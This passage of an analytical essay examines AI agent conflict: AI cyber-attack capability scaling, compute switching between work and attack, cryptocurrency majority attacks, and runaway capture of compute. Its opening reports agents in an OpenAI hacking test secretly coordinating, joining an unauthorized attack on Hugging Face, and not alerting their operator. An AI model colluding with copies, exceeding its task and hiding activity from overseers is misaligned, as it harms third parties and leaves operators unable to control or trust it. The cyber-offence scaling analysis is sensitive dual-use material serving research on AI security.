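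A larger case arose by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from one internal model. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent passed its work to another that had the same task and a much larger computing budget.

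This looks like the self-sacrifice Shulman describes, but the agents often had little to lose. Those who organised the experiments looked for volunteers whose budgets had nearly run out or who believed they could no longer pass the test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent that reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent dropped a risky experiment because the danger to its own task outweighed the likely benefit to the group.

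The agents also developed rules much like the property and contracts in Hanson's reply. They named owners for shared resources, let others veto risky actions, and occasionally traded favours. The rules sometimes failed, and after cases of mistaken identity some agents began to sign their messages so others could check who sent them. Such rules were evidently useful even to copies of one model working towards a common goal.

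Perrault and Wilder point out that the public evidence doesn't settle why the agents helped each other. The agents may have cared about the group's success, or their goals may have happened to match. An agent that cares about its group should keep helping a copy even when their interests diverge, while one that helps only because their goals match should stop.

Whatever their reasons, the agents were not helping their owner. METR found that they often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and Axios reports that none of them alerted OpenAI. In the model's terms, copies that OpenAI was running had begun to act as a separate contender. A company that trains its copies to be loyal to one another would also have to make sure that they are loyal to the company, and testing their loyalty to the group wouldn't show this.

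## Whether more compute keeps buying more successful attacks

A contender gains from running more copies, however loyal, only if extra compute keeps producing more successful attacks. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In its tests, the best models keep improving with larger compute budgets, although each further gain takes more compute than the last, and weaker models stop improving early. But the tests measure only the attacker's side, so they don't supply the number that matters most in the economic models.

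### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's best-known test of this kind is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt. AISI planted the weaknesses, and nobody defends the network.

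Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). The table adds results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and from its joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026). Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3's developer planned to make that model publicly downloadable too.

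| Date of report | Model | Attempts completed | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| July 2026 | Most capable US models | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

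With only ten attempts per model, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. The best average rose from 22 steps to 28.5 in about three months, which is probably better evidence of progress.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Mythos was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with more. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled with tokens left. AISI doesn't know whether models stall because they can't solve the next step or because they lose track of a long task.

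Newer models also gain more from a large token budget on shorter hacking tasks. AISI estimated how long a task can take a human expert before a model's success rate on it falls below 80 percent. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. For one slightly weaker model, the length rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

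### The rising price of each gain

A model can keep improving as its token budget grows, even though each extra token helps less. When AISI and the security company Irregular tested models on shorter tasks in early 2026, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60 percent, nearly 50 times as many as it needed to reach 30 percent.

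This is probably because tasks vary in length. AISI found that the compute an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. Each larger token budget therefore lets agents complete a few more tasks. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens.

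An attacker who doesn't care which target it hits may do better by spreading its compute. In AISI's example, 50 million tokens produce an average of 0.3 successes when used on one target and 1.25 when divided equally among 25. Adding copies then increases successful attacks in proportion until the easy targets run out. Spreading compute doesn't help an attacker who wants one particular target, or one whose targets all resemble The Last Ones, where 2 million tokens would achieve nothing.

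Irregular suggests judging attacks by their cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that this cost first falls as the budget for each attempt grows, because very short attempts almost never succeed, and later rises, because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. So even with a hard target, an attacker should at some point start again instead of continuing.

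### Security as a spending race

Soon after AISI published its April results, the writer Drew Breunig argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) that security had become a spending race. If models keep finding ways in for as long as someone buys tokens, a defender has to spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Breunig compared this to proof of work, which cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin use to reward whoever does the most computing.

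Breunig put the cost of one Mythos attempt at $12,500, which is almost certainly far too high. In July, AISI reported that a 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. Mythos probably cost more per token than Opus, but even at ten times the price, an attempt would have cost $850. Breunig's figure works out at $125 per million tokens, compared with 85 cents for Opus. Much of the gap probably exists because an agent mostly rereads its own earlier work, which developers charge far less for than new text.

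The correction doesn't refute the argument, since a race depends on how much each side spends relative to the other. But the correction does change who can take part. At $12,500 an attempt, only well-funded attackers could afford many failures, but at $85 a small criminal group could afford hundreds.

Breunig also argued that cheaper tokens wouldn't save defenders money, because they lower attackers' costs too. The value of getting in limits how much attackers will spend. Suppose they will spend up to $10,000 to find a flaw worth that much. At $1 per million tokens, they can buy 10 billion tokens, and at 10 cents they can buy 100 billion. A defender who has to match them pays $10,000 either way, and if the odds depend only on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, as in the ratio form, they stay the same too.

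This works only if there are always more flaws to find, and Breunig made an exception for models that reach diminishing returns. If a defender can find nearly every flaw, cheaper tokens do lower its costs, as they did in the calculation based on Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. AISI's test also covered only the attacker's side. Mythos exploited weaknesses that AISI had planted and nobody was trying to remove. A defender might have needed far fewer tokens to find and fix them than Mythos needed to exploit them, or far more.

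The programmer antirez objected to the comparison with proof of work for a different reason. In proof of work, enough computing is certain to produce a winning answer. But a model that searches the same program repeatedly eventually starts to repeat itself, and from then on its ability limits what it can find. For example, one flaw in the OpenBSD operating system appears only when several mistakes combine. When antirez tried weaker models on it, they sometimes identified individual mistakes but not how they combined. According to antirez, a weak model could run forever without finding the flaw, so the side with better models, and earlier access to them, will win.

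If antirez is right, a defender who searches thoroughly with the best available model is in little danger from attackers with the same model, however many copies they run. The main danger is from attackers with a better model. AISI estimated in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking skill, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders with early access to closed models would have about four to seven months to find and fix the flaws that the next open models could exploit.

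### A better-protected network

In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder test that support antirez's view. The new network, Zero Energy, follows many recommended security practices, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network with no human help. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

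GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra turned certain failure into near-certain success, and moving to GPT-6.2 Astra then cut the cost by about 60 percent. A larger budget might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would have had to raise the success rate enormously to match GPT-6 Astra's.

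Zero Energy was still easier than many real targets. It ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to the attack (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public couldn't simply repeat the attack with the released versions.

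The same models fail more often on real products. Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found flaws in widely used software that the older model had missed. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the hardest group.

### Repeated attempts by similar copies

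The simplest use of cheap copying is to make many attempts at once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April. At that rate, ten attempts have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. An attacker often needs to get in only once, so on this calculation someone who runs ten copies of a model that usually fails will almost certainly succeed.

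The calculation has two problems. The smaller one is that ten attempts are too few to estimate p precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and at 7 percent, ten more attempts would produce at least one success only about half the time.

The larger problem is that copies of one model share the same weaknesses. All ten attempts were on the same network, and Mythos evidently had the skills to break into it. On another network, every copy might get stuck at the same point. Suppose each attempt by a model has a 60 percent chance of success on half of all networks and no chance on the other half. The average success rate on a single attempt is still 30 percent, but extra attempts help much less than if each had an independent 30 percent chance. The next table compares these two cases with a third, in which a model always breaks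 into 30 percent of networks and never into the rest.

| Attempts on each network | Independent attempts | Half of networks out of reach | 70% of networks out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 30% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 50% | 30% |

All three models would score the same on a test that gave them one attempt at each of many networks. To tell them apart, a tester would have to give each model several attempts at each network and count the networks it never breaks into.

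An attacker can reduce the problem by using different models. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, though they did better overall. An older model might therefore succeed where every copy of a newer one fails. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a case in which one model built on a different model's progress, which saved time and money. Attempts that build on each other can do better than independent ones.

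In a defended network, failed attempts can also make later ones harder. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt after another, each with a 30 percent chance of success, and every failure has a 50 percent chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out. Even with no limit on attempts, the attacker gets in only 46 percent of the time. Copies can avoid some of this by attacking all at once, before the defender can react, though a sudden rush may be easier to notice. The Last Ones has no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI's results don't show how much this matters.

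Running many copies is also a poor substitute for giving one copy a larger budget. If an attacker divides 100 million tokens among ten copies that work separately, each gets 10 million, and every model that completed The Last Ones needed at least three times that many. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, including hacking, and found that letting a model submit repeated answers helped on most of them, while the value of parallel attempts varied. Copies that share what they learn could behave more like a single long attempt, but they would no longer be independent.

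### Why these tests don't measure decisiveness

One might hope to read m, the decisiveness of a contest, off AISI's curves, since they show how success rises with effort. In the ratio form, the odds of winning depend on the two sides' efforts like this:

p1/(1 − p1) = (G1/G2)^m

Estimating m therefore requires knowing both sides' efforts and how the odds change with their ratio. AISI varied only the attacker's effort. Nobody was defending in The Last Ones, so G2 was arguably zero, in which case the formula gives any attacker a 100 percent chance of success. But most models failed, because the network was difficult to attack even without a defender.

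One could instead treat that difficulty as a fixed amount of defence. In AISI's example, a model's success rate rises from 5 to 30 percent as its budget grows 25-fold. Its odds rise about eightfold, which would make m about 0.65. But this number doesn't measure decisiveness, partly because it comes from an average over many tasks. The average can rise gradually even if success on each individual target rises very steeply. For example, if every task has a threshold budget below which the model always fails and above which it always succeeds, and these thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average success rate still rises smoothly with the budget.

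More importantly, the curve doesn't show what happens when the defender spends more. Let A be the attacker's budget and D the defender's, and suppose that the attacker's odds of success are

c × A^a / D^b

where c is any built-in advantage. The ratio form is the special case in which a and b are equal, and their common value is m. AISI's example suggests that a is about 0.65, but gives no information about b. If b is 0.3, doubling both budgets raises the attacker's odds by about 27 percent. If b is 1, it lowers them by about 22 percent. So even a perfect measurement of the attacker's curve can't show which side gains when both add copies.

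An experiment to measure m would need to vary both sides' budgets. Researchers could build many networks without planted weaknesses and give each to a team of defending agents, which would search for flaws, repair them and watch for intruders. Attacking agents would then try to break in. Each side's budget might be 10, 30, 100 or 300 million tokens, and researchers would run all 16 combinations on every network. They could then estimate a, b and c from the attackers' success rates.

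The combinations with equal budgets would be especially informative. If the attackers' success rate stayed the same as both budgets grew from 10 million tokens to 300 million, that would support scale invariance, and with it the view that growth on both sides changes nothing. If the rate rose and then fell, that would support the view that enough copies favour the defender. Repeating the experiment with different models on each side would show how many tokens a better model is worth.

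Some researchers already run contests with AI agents on both sides. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), simulated intruders try to fly through one of four gates to the centre of an area while a team of defending agents tries to intercept them. The researchers varied the number of intruders but used the same cheap model for all of them, so that every defending team faced the same opponent. The contest is about physical space, so its results wouldn't carry over to software, but its design is closer to what is needed than a test in which agents attack a passive network.

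RAND recommends testing models against active defenders, and AISI plans to add active defences to its networks. That would make the tests more realistic, but if the defence always has the same budget, the tests will still measure only how success varies with the attacker's effort.

The experiment doesn't look prohibitively expensive. If neither side had a built-in advantage, about 90 contests in which one side has twice the other's budget would usually be enough to tell an m of 1, where the better-funded side wins 67 percent of the time, from an m of 2, where it wins 80 percent. At prices like those of the Zero Energy runs, the compute for these contests would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Building the networks would probably cost more, since, as Constantin notes, AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. The researchers would also need many different networks, because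 90 contests on one network would mostly measure whether the model has a blind spot there.

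## How easily compute can switch from work to attack

Compute that could be used to attack can usually do paid work instead. If machines can switch between the two instantly and without loss, an attack costs their owner only the income they would have earned in that time, and any working machine could also be used to attack.

The guns-and-butter model already assumes that resources convert freely between work and fighting, so making compute fully fungible doesn't change the share the model predicts will go to fighting. But the model has each contender choose one split between guns and butter and keep it, whereas a contender with fungible compute can put all of it into fighting for one night and return it to work in the morning.

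If an attack needs 1,000 machines for 12 hours and each rents for $2 an hour, renting them costs $24,000. A contender that diverts its own machines loses the same amount if each would have earned $2 an hour. The alternative is to keep 1,000 machines only for fighting. Owning them may cost less than renting, say $1.50 an hour each, but the owner pays that all year.

| Attacks a year | Yearly cost of renting or diverting machines | Yearly cost of a dedicated force |
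|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24,000 | $13.1 million |
| 10 | $240,000 | $13.1 million |
| 100 | $2.4 million | $13.1 million |
| 600 | $14.4 million | $13.1 million |

With these numbers, a dedicated force is cheaper only if it fights more than three quarters of the time. A contender that diverts 1,000 machines to fighting for half a day each year has an average fighting share of 0.14 percent, but all 1,000 fight during that half day. A contender's spending on dedicated attackers would therefore be a poor guide to how large an attack it could launch.

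Matching those 1,000 machines around the clock would cost a defender $17.5 million a year at the rental price, to stop a $24,000 attack. But the defender may also be able to switch its working machines to defence when an attack comes. If it notices the attack after an hour and switches them then, it loses 11 hours of their work, worth $22,000. How well this works depends heavily on how quickly the defender notices, and an attack that takes only minutes may be over before any machines have switched.

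### What limits switching

An agent that a company has trained to answer customers may be bad at breaking into networks. But a contender can store a trained attacker as a file and load it only when needed, whereas an army has to keep soldiers with rare skills on its payroll between wars. Most of the expense of a specialised agent is then in training it once.

Nor does a loss of strength on switching necessarily reduce fighting. If both sides' machines are half as good at fighting as they would be with the right training, the halves cancel out in the ratio form and the fighting share stays at m/(m + 1). The loss matters when only one side suffers it. With equal compute and m = 1, a side that gets half a unit of guns from each machine wins 41 percent of the time. It also has to put 59 percent of its compute into fighting, against its opponent's 41 percent. (These figures follow from the published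 formulas but are not published results.)

Access to targets is harder to store. A thousand machines are useless to an attacker with no way into a target, and finding one can take months, but this search may need few machines. Running five machines for 90 days costs $21,600 at the same rent, which almost doubles the cost of the attack but leaves it far below the cost of a dedicated force. A defender that changes its systems often can make the stored access useless before the attacker uses it.

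Companies that rent out compute, or sell the use of a model, can refuse to serve attackers. Suppose a contender would lose $10 million if its cloud provider closed its account, and an attack has a 5 percent chance of causing that. The expected loss is $500,000, about 20 times the rent for the compute used in the attack. The risk of losing an account deters an established company more than a criminal who opens an account under a false name, and it doesn't deter a contender that owns its machines and runs a model anyone can download.

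Contracts work in a similar way. If the 1,000 machines serve customers who leave when the service stops, and the owner needs a month to replace those customers, a 12-hour attack costs $1.44 million in lost income instead of $24,000. But attacking with machines that would have stood idle overnight costs their owner little more than electricity.

Contracts and the fear of losing customers limit owners who decide to attack, but they did not hold back the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were running on OpenAI's compute and were already working on hacking tasks.

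### Workers who can become raiders

When people or machines can easily switch from work to attack, the pay for work affects how many of them attack. Higher pay makes attacking less attractive, but a richer economy also has more to steal. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2011), in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, worked out which effect is larger.

In their model, an economy has two industries that both use capital and labour. One is capital-intensive, like oil, and the other is labour-intensive, like coffee. World markets set the prices of both goods. Workers can leave industry to raid, which requires labour but no capital. If X workers raid, they take a fraction A(X) of everything the economy produces and share it equally. More raiders take more in total, but they get in each other's way, so each takes less.

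Let K and L be the amounts of capital and labour, r the earnings of a unit of capital, and w the wage. With free entry into raiding, work and raiding must pay the same:

A(X)/X × (rK + w(L − X)) = (1 − A(X)) × w

The left side is one raider's share of the loot, and the right side is what a worker keeps after theft. The equation simplifies to

A(X)/X = w/(rK + wL)

So each raider takes a fraction of output equal to one worker's wage divided by total income, both measured as if nobody raided. Because crowding lowers the fraction each raider takes as X grows, anything that lowers wages relative to total income brings in more raiders.

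A boom in the capital-intensive industry increases conflict. As that industry expands, it draws capital and workers from the labour-intensive one, which releases more workers per unit of capital than the growing industry would employ at the old wage. Wages fall, returns to capital rise, and some workers turn to raiding. A boom in the labour-intensive industry raises wages and reduces conflict.

A small price change can cause a large increase in raiding. In one of Dal Bó and Dal Bó's numerical examples, there are 100 workers and 100 units of capital, and X raiders steal the fraction X/(150 + X) of output. By their equations, if the price of the capital-intensive good rises from 0.90 to 0.95 of the other good's price, the number of raiders rises from about 23 to 36, and the stolen fraction of output rises from 13 to 19 percent. Even the raiders end up poorer than they would be without raiding.

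Better technology can have the same effect as a higher price. In another example, a 5 percent improvement in the capital-intensive industry's technology increases total output, but further improvements reduce it because so many workers leave to raid. Large enough improvements make even the owners of capital poorer.

An oil boom often raises wages, at least while capital can't move between industries. Dal Bó and Dal Bó show that conflict can still increase, because the loot may grow faster than the wage. If wages rise by 5 percent and capital's earnings by 20 percent, work pays better than before, but the appeal of raiding has grown more. They cite Dube and Vargas's study of Colombia, which found that conflict increased both when the price of coffee fell and when the price of oil rose. This fits the model well, though the evidence comes from only one country.

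The results hold whether one large group does all the raiding or many small ones compete. They also hold if raiders use some capital, as long as raiding is more labour-intensive than the economy as a whole.

### Compute in place of labour

The same equations work for machines. Suppose there are C units of compute, each of which earns v by working, and that land, factories and human labour earn F between them. If X units attack and can switch freely, the condition becomes

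A(X)/X = v/(F + vC)

Multiplying both sides by X shows how much compute attacks:

fraction of compute attacking = (fraction of income stolen)/(compute's share of income)

Compute's share here is vC/(F + vC), the fraction of total income it would earn if all compute worked. If compute earned 2 percent of all income and attackers stole 1 percent, half of all compute would be attacking. Attacks on that scale don't seem to be happening, so the limits on switching and on access to targets must matter a great deal at present.

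To see what cheaper compute does, take the form that Dal Bó and Dal Bó used in their example, A(X) = X/(h + X), where h can stand for the strength of defences. The amount of compute that attacks is then

X = F/v + C − h

if that lies between zero and C. Otherwise, either no compute attacks or all of it does. The following figures extend the published model and are not published results. They start with 100 units of compute that earn 1 each, other income of 100, and h = 180.

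| Change from the starting point | Compute attacking | Income stolen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 100 | 10% |
| Other income rises by 20% | 40 of 100 | 18% |
| Pay for compute rises by 20% | 3 of 100 | 2% |
| Compute and defences double, pay falls to 0.60 | 7 of 200 | 2% |
| Compute and defences double, pay falls to 0.50 | 40 of 200 | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% |
| Compute and defences double, pay falls to 0.45 | 62 of 200 | 15% |

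The last column is the pay that attacking machines give up, divided by the total income if all compute worked. For example, when pay falls to 0.50, 40 attacking machines give up 20 out of 200.

The second and third rows of figures match the oil and coffee booms. Machines move from work to attack when things that compute doesn't produce become more valuable, and they return to work when it pays better.

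If defences grow in step with compute, the effect of cheaper compute depends on whether compute's total pay rises or falls. Suppose 100 units of compute earn 1 each, and the supply then doubles. If the price falls to 0.60, total pay rises from 100 to 120, so compute's share of income rises and machines move into production. If the price falls to 0.45, total pay drops to 90 and machines move into attack. Total pay is more likely to rise if copies can easily replace people and other inputs, since buyers will then want much more compute as it gets cheaper. It is more likely to fall if extra copies have to wait for something scarce, such as energy or a person's approval. Epoch AI estimates that demand for compute is growing faster than supply, so the incentive to use compute for work is probably stronger for now. That incentive will weaken if copying eventually pushes pay down to running cost.

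If defences don't grow, cheaper compute moves far more machines into attack. With h still at 180 and compute doubled to 200 units, 187 units attack if work pays 0.60, and all 200 attack if it pays 0.50. The formula exaggerates the shift because it assumes that the pay for work stays the same however many machines leave it. In reality, pay would rise and draw some of them back.

The model also requires attacks to use compute more intensively than the rest of the economy does. This is probably true of cyberattacks that agents carry out alone. It may not be true if each attack needs a skilled person or a bribed employee, in which case a glut of compute would add fewer attackers.

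### Why specialised machines make attacks dearer

Proof-of-work cryptocurrencies are a real example of computing power that can either work or attack. Computers called miners compete to add each new block of payments to a shared record, and the winner earns a reward. If two versions of the record conflict, the network accepts the one with more computing behind it, so anyone with more than half of the computing power can rewrite recent history. An attacker can then double-spend by paying someone, receiving goods or money in return, and publishing a version of the record in which the payment never happened.

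Budish (2025), in *Trust at Scale*, analyses what it costs to prevent such attacks. Suppose that N machines mine, each costs c to run for the time it takes to add a block, and the reward for a block is p. Miners join until they break even, so

N × c = p

An attacker needs more machines than the honest miners have, for as long as the attack lasts. In Budish's main example, the cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest miners' computing power for about 14 blocks. It costs 1.43 × 14, or about 20, times what honest miners spend on one block. If V is what the attacker can gain, the currency is safe only if

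20 × p > V

The reward for every block must therefore be at least 5 percent of what an attacker could gain from one attack. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so protection against a $1 billion attack would cost $2.6 trillion a year. The defence must run continuously, while the attacker pays for only a few hours, as in the example of the 1,000 machines.

An attack may cost nothing, because the attacker also collects the rewards for the blocks in its own version of the record. Budish shows that these rewards cover the whole cost if the attacker's machines are as cheap to run as everyone else's, the attack doesn't lower the currency's price, and the network doesn't make mining harder during the attack.

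All this assumes that the attacker can use its machines for something else afterwards. Bitcoin miners use chips that do one calculation extremely well and are useless for almost everything else, so if an attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, the attacker's chips would lose their value. Budish puts the running costs and rent for an attack at roughly $5 million, with rewards of about $250,000 a block, and the cost of the chips needed to match the honest miners at about $12.5 billion. An attacker who loses the chips therefore pays about 2,500 times as much.

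General hardware doesn't have this effect, because its owner can move it to another job the next day. It also can't do much against Bitcoin. Budish estimates that all of Amazon's cloud computers would add only about 0.05 percent to Bitcoin's mining power.

Specialised chips protect a currency only if a successful attack would make the chips worthless, and Budish doesn't think this is a good foundation for security. A currency that can collapse is a danger to its honest users, and someone who has bet against it might attack it to make its price fall.

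The chips that run AI agents are much more like general hardware. Using them to break into a bank doesn't make them less useful for writing software, so an attacker risks little beyond a few hours of lost work unless someone punishes it. Budish compares proof of work to a bank that relies entirely on guards. An ordinary bank needs fewer guards because it can call the police, who protect many banks at once, and because robbers may go to prison. A court that seizes an attacker's machines, or a provider that closes its account, could raise the cost of an attack by AI agents much as specialised chips do for Bitcoin, but only if someone can identify the attacker.

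### The 2020 attacks on Ethereum Classic

No one has carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin, but smaller currencies have been attacked. *51% Attacks*, from MIT's Digital Currency Initiative, explains that a small share of a large currency's miners can overwhelm a small currency that their machines can also mine. Rental markets make this easier still, since an attacker can pay for a few hours of computing power instead of buying machines. In 2019 and 2020, the project detected more than 40 cases in which miners replaced at least six blocks of a currency's record. Some involved double-spending, and there is evidence that some used rented computing power.

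Ethereum Classic, which split off from Ethereum, suffered three such attacks in August 2020. Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack* reconstructs the first, which began on 31 July. The attacker withdrew about 807,000 coins from an exchange and started mining a secret version of the record, in which the coins went to its own wallets. Meanwhile, it publicly sent the same coins back to the exchange, which credited them, so the attacker had hours to sell them. After about 12 hours, it published the secret version and the deposits disappeared.

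The attacker gained coins worth $5.6 million for about $192,000 of rented computing power. The attacker also earned about 13,000 coins in mining rewards, worth roughly $90,000, or nearly half of the rent. According to Bitquery, the attacker had paid double the usual price. At the usual price, the rewards would have covered almost all of the rent, much as Budish's analysis predicts. The match is approximate because some of the rewards came from mining before and after the attack.

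The rent is also an estimate. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic 51% Chain Attack July 31, 2020* calculated it from a price chart, assuming that the attacker rented everything on offer. The rental price reached a record during the attack and fell when the attack ended. So renting is cheap only while the attacker needs a small part of the market. An attacker who needed much more compute might have been unable to afford it or to find enough machines to rent.

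The same attacker struck again on 6 August. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August* reports that this attack lasted 15 hours and double-spent about 238,000 coins. The third attack, on 29 August, replaced more than 7,000 blocks. By then, enough computing power to attack the currency cost about $4,860 an hour in theory, according to The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020).

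Fungible machines can leave a defence as easily as they can join an attack. Sinclair (2020) reports that the currency's total mining power fell sharply after the first two attacks, which made the next one cheaper. ETC Labs, a company that supports the currency, tried to keep mining power steady through what it called defensive mining, but this failed to stop the third attack.

The currency's developers later changed its mining method. According to documentation by meowsbits, one side effect was that rental markets such as NiceHash no longer offered mining power for it by default. This removed the most convenient way to rent the power for an attack, though an attack was still possible.

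These attacks show that people will switch rented machines to attack when it is profitable, but AI agents would find switching harder. A mining attack uses the same calculation as honest mining, so the same machines can do both. Anyone can reach the target over the internet, and an attacker with a large enough majority is almost certain to succeed. An AI agent has to find a way into each target and may fail however much compute it has. But it doesn't need more compute than the target's defenders combined, because one flaw they missed may be enough to let it in.

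### Botnets that mine or attack

A botnet is a network of devices that a criminal has infected and controls remotely. Its operator can use it to mine cryptocurrency or, usually for money, to flood a website with traffic until the site stops working. When cryptocurrency rises in value, mining pays better, so the model predicts fewer attacks.

*A matter of profit* (2021), by the security company Kaspersky, found 31 percent fewer flooding attacks in the last quarter of 2020 than in the quarter before, as cryptocurrency prices rose. It suggested that operators had moved some botnets from attacks to mining. A year later, cryptocurrency prices fell and attacks reached a record, according to Kaspersky's *DDoS attacks hit a record high in Q4 2021* (2022), which describes the two uses as interchangeable. The Cyber Post quotes the company as calling them only "partially interchangeable".

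The evidence is suggestive at best. Kaspersky compared totals and doesn't report tracking whether individual botnets switched between attacks and mining. Attacks had already fallen in the third quarter of 2020, while mining infections rose only slightly from August. The rise in attacks at the end of 2021 also had other likely causes, including holiday sales and school exams, which bring more attacks every year.

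Botnet operators can also switch to attacking more easily than most owners of AI agents could. They don't pay for the devices or the electricity, have no customers to lose, and need little skill to flood a website. But their machines are poorly suited to AI work. Flooding relies mainly on internet connections, so an infected home router can send junk traffic without being able to run a capable agent. An attacker who wanted a botnet of AI agents would have to capture much more powerful machines, whose owners usually watch them more closely.

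## Whether captured compute lets one side take everything

An attacker that captured machines powerful enough to run AI agents could load its own copies onto them and use those copies to capture more machines. Each success would make the next one easier, and one side might end up with all the compute. Whether this happens depends mostly on the decisiveness of the fighting, m, and on how much of the captured compute the attacker can keep and use.

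A side gains strength more slowly by conquering people than by capturing machines. Suppose two sides have 1,000 people each, and side 1 conquers 200 of side 2's. If side 1 needs one guard for every ten conquered people, it has only 980 of its own people free to work or fight. It may eventually recruit some of the 200, but it has to win them over and train them first. If each side had 1,000 machines instead, and side 1 captured 200 of side 2's and loaded its own copies onto them, it would have 1,200 machines the same day.

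### Fighting over the resource that supports the fighters

The guns-and-butter model excludes this feedback. Hirshleifer allowed for it in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, where the contenders fight over their resources, R, instead of butter. His examples include gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners defending their claims in the California gold rush, and territorial animals.

Suppose that the total amount of compute is fixed and that all of it is open to seizure. Side 1 holds R1 and uses a fraction f1 of it to fight, so its fighting effort is f1 × R1. The contest then divides the compute according to the two sides' efforts:

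R1/R2 = (f1R1 / f2R2)^m

The new holdings determine how hard each side can fight in the next round. In a steady state, another round leaves the division unchanged, so R1/R2 is the same on both sides of the equation. Dividing through by (R1/R2)^m gives (R1/R2)^(1 − m) = (f1/f2)^m, and therefore

R1/R2 = (f1/f2)^(m/(1 − m))

If side 1's fighting share is 20 percent higher than side 2's, side 1 ends up with 1.2 times as much compute as side 2 at m = 0.5 and about 5.2 times as much at m = 0.9, where the exponent is 9. The table shows how side 1's lead grows if the two sides start with equal compute and keep their fighting shares constant.

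| Decisiveness (m) | R1/R2 after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.18 | 1.96 | 2.91 | 5.16 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.49 | 6.19 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 1.31 | 37 | over a trillion | no limit |

When m is below 1, each round adds proportionally less to the lead than the round before, and the lead stops growing. At m = 1, it grows by 20 percent every round. When m is above 1, side 1 can pull ahead without a higher fighting share. At m = 1.5, if both sides fight equally hard and side 1 starts with 1 percent more compute, it has about 78 times as much as side 2 after 15 rounds. The steady-state formula still gives a division of compute when m is above 1, but the smallest disturbance would upset it. Hirshleifer's first condition for anarchy to last is therefore that m is low enough for extra fighting to bring strongly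 diminishing returns.

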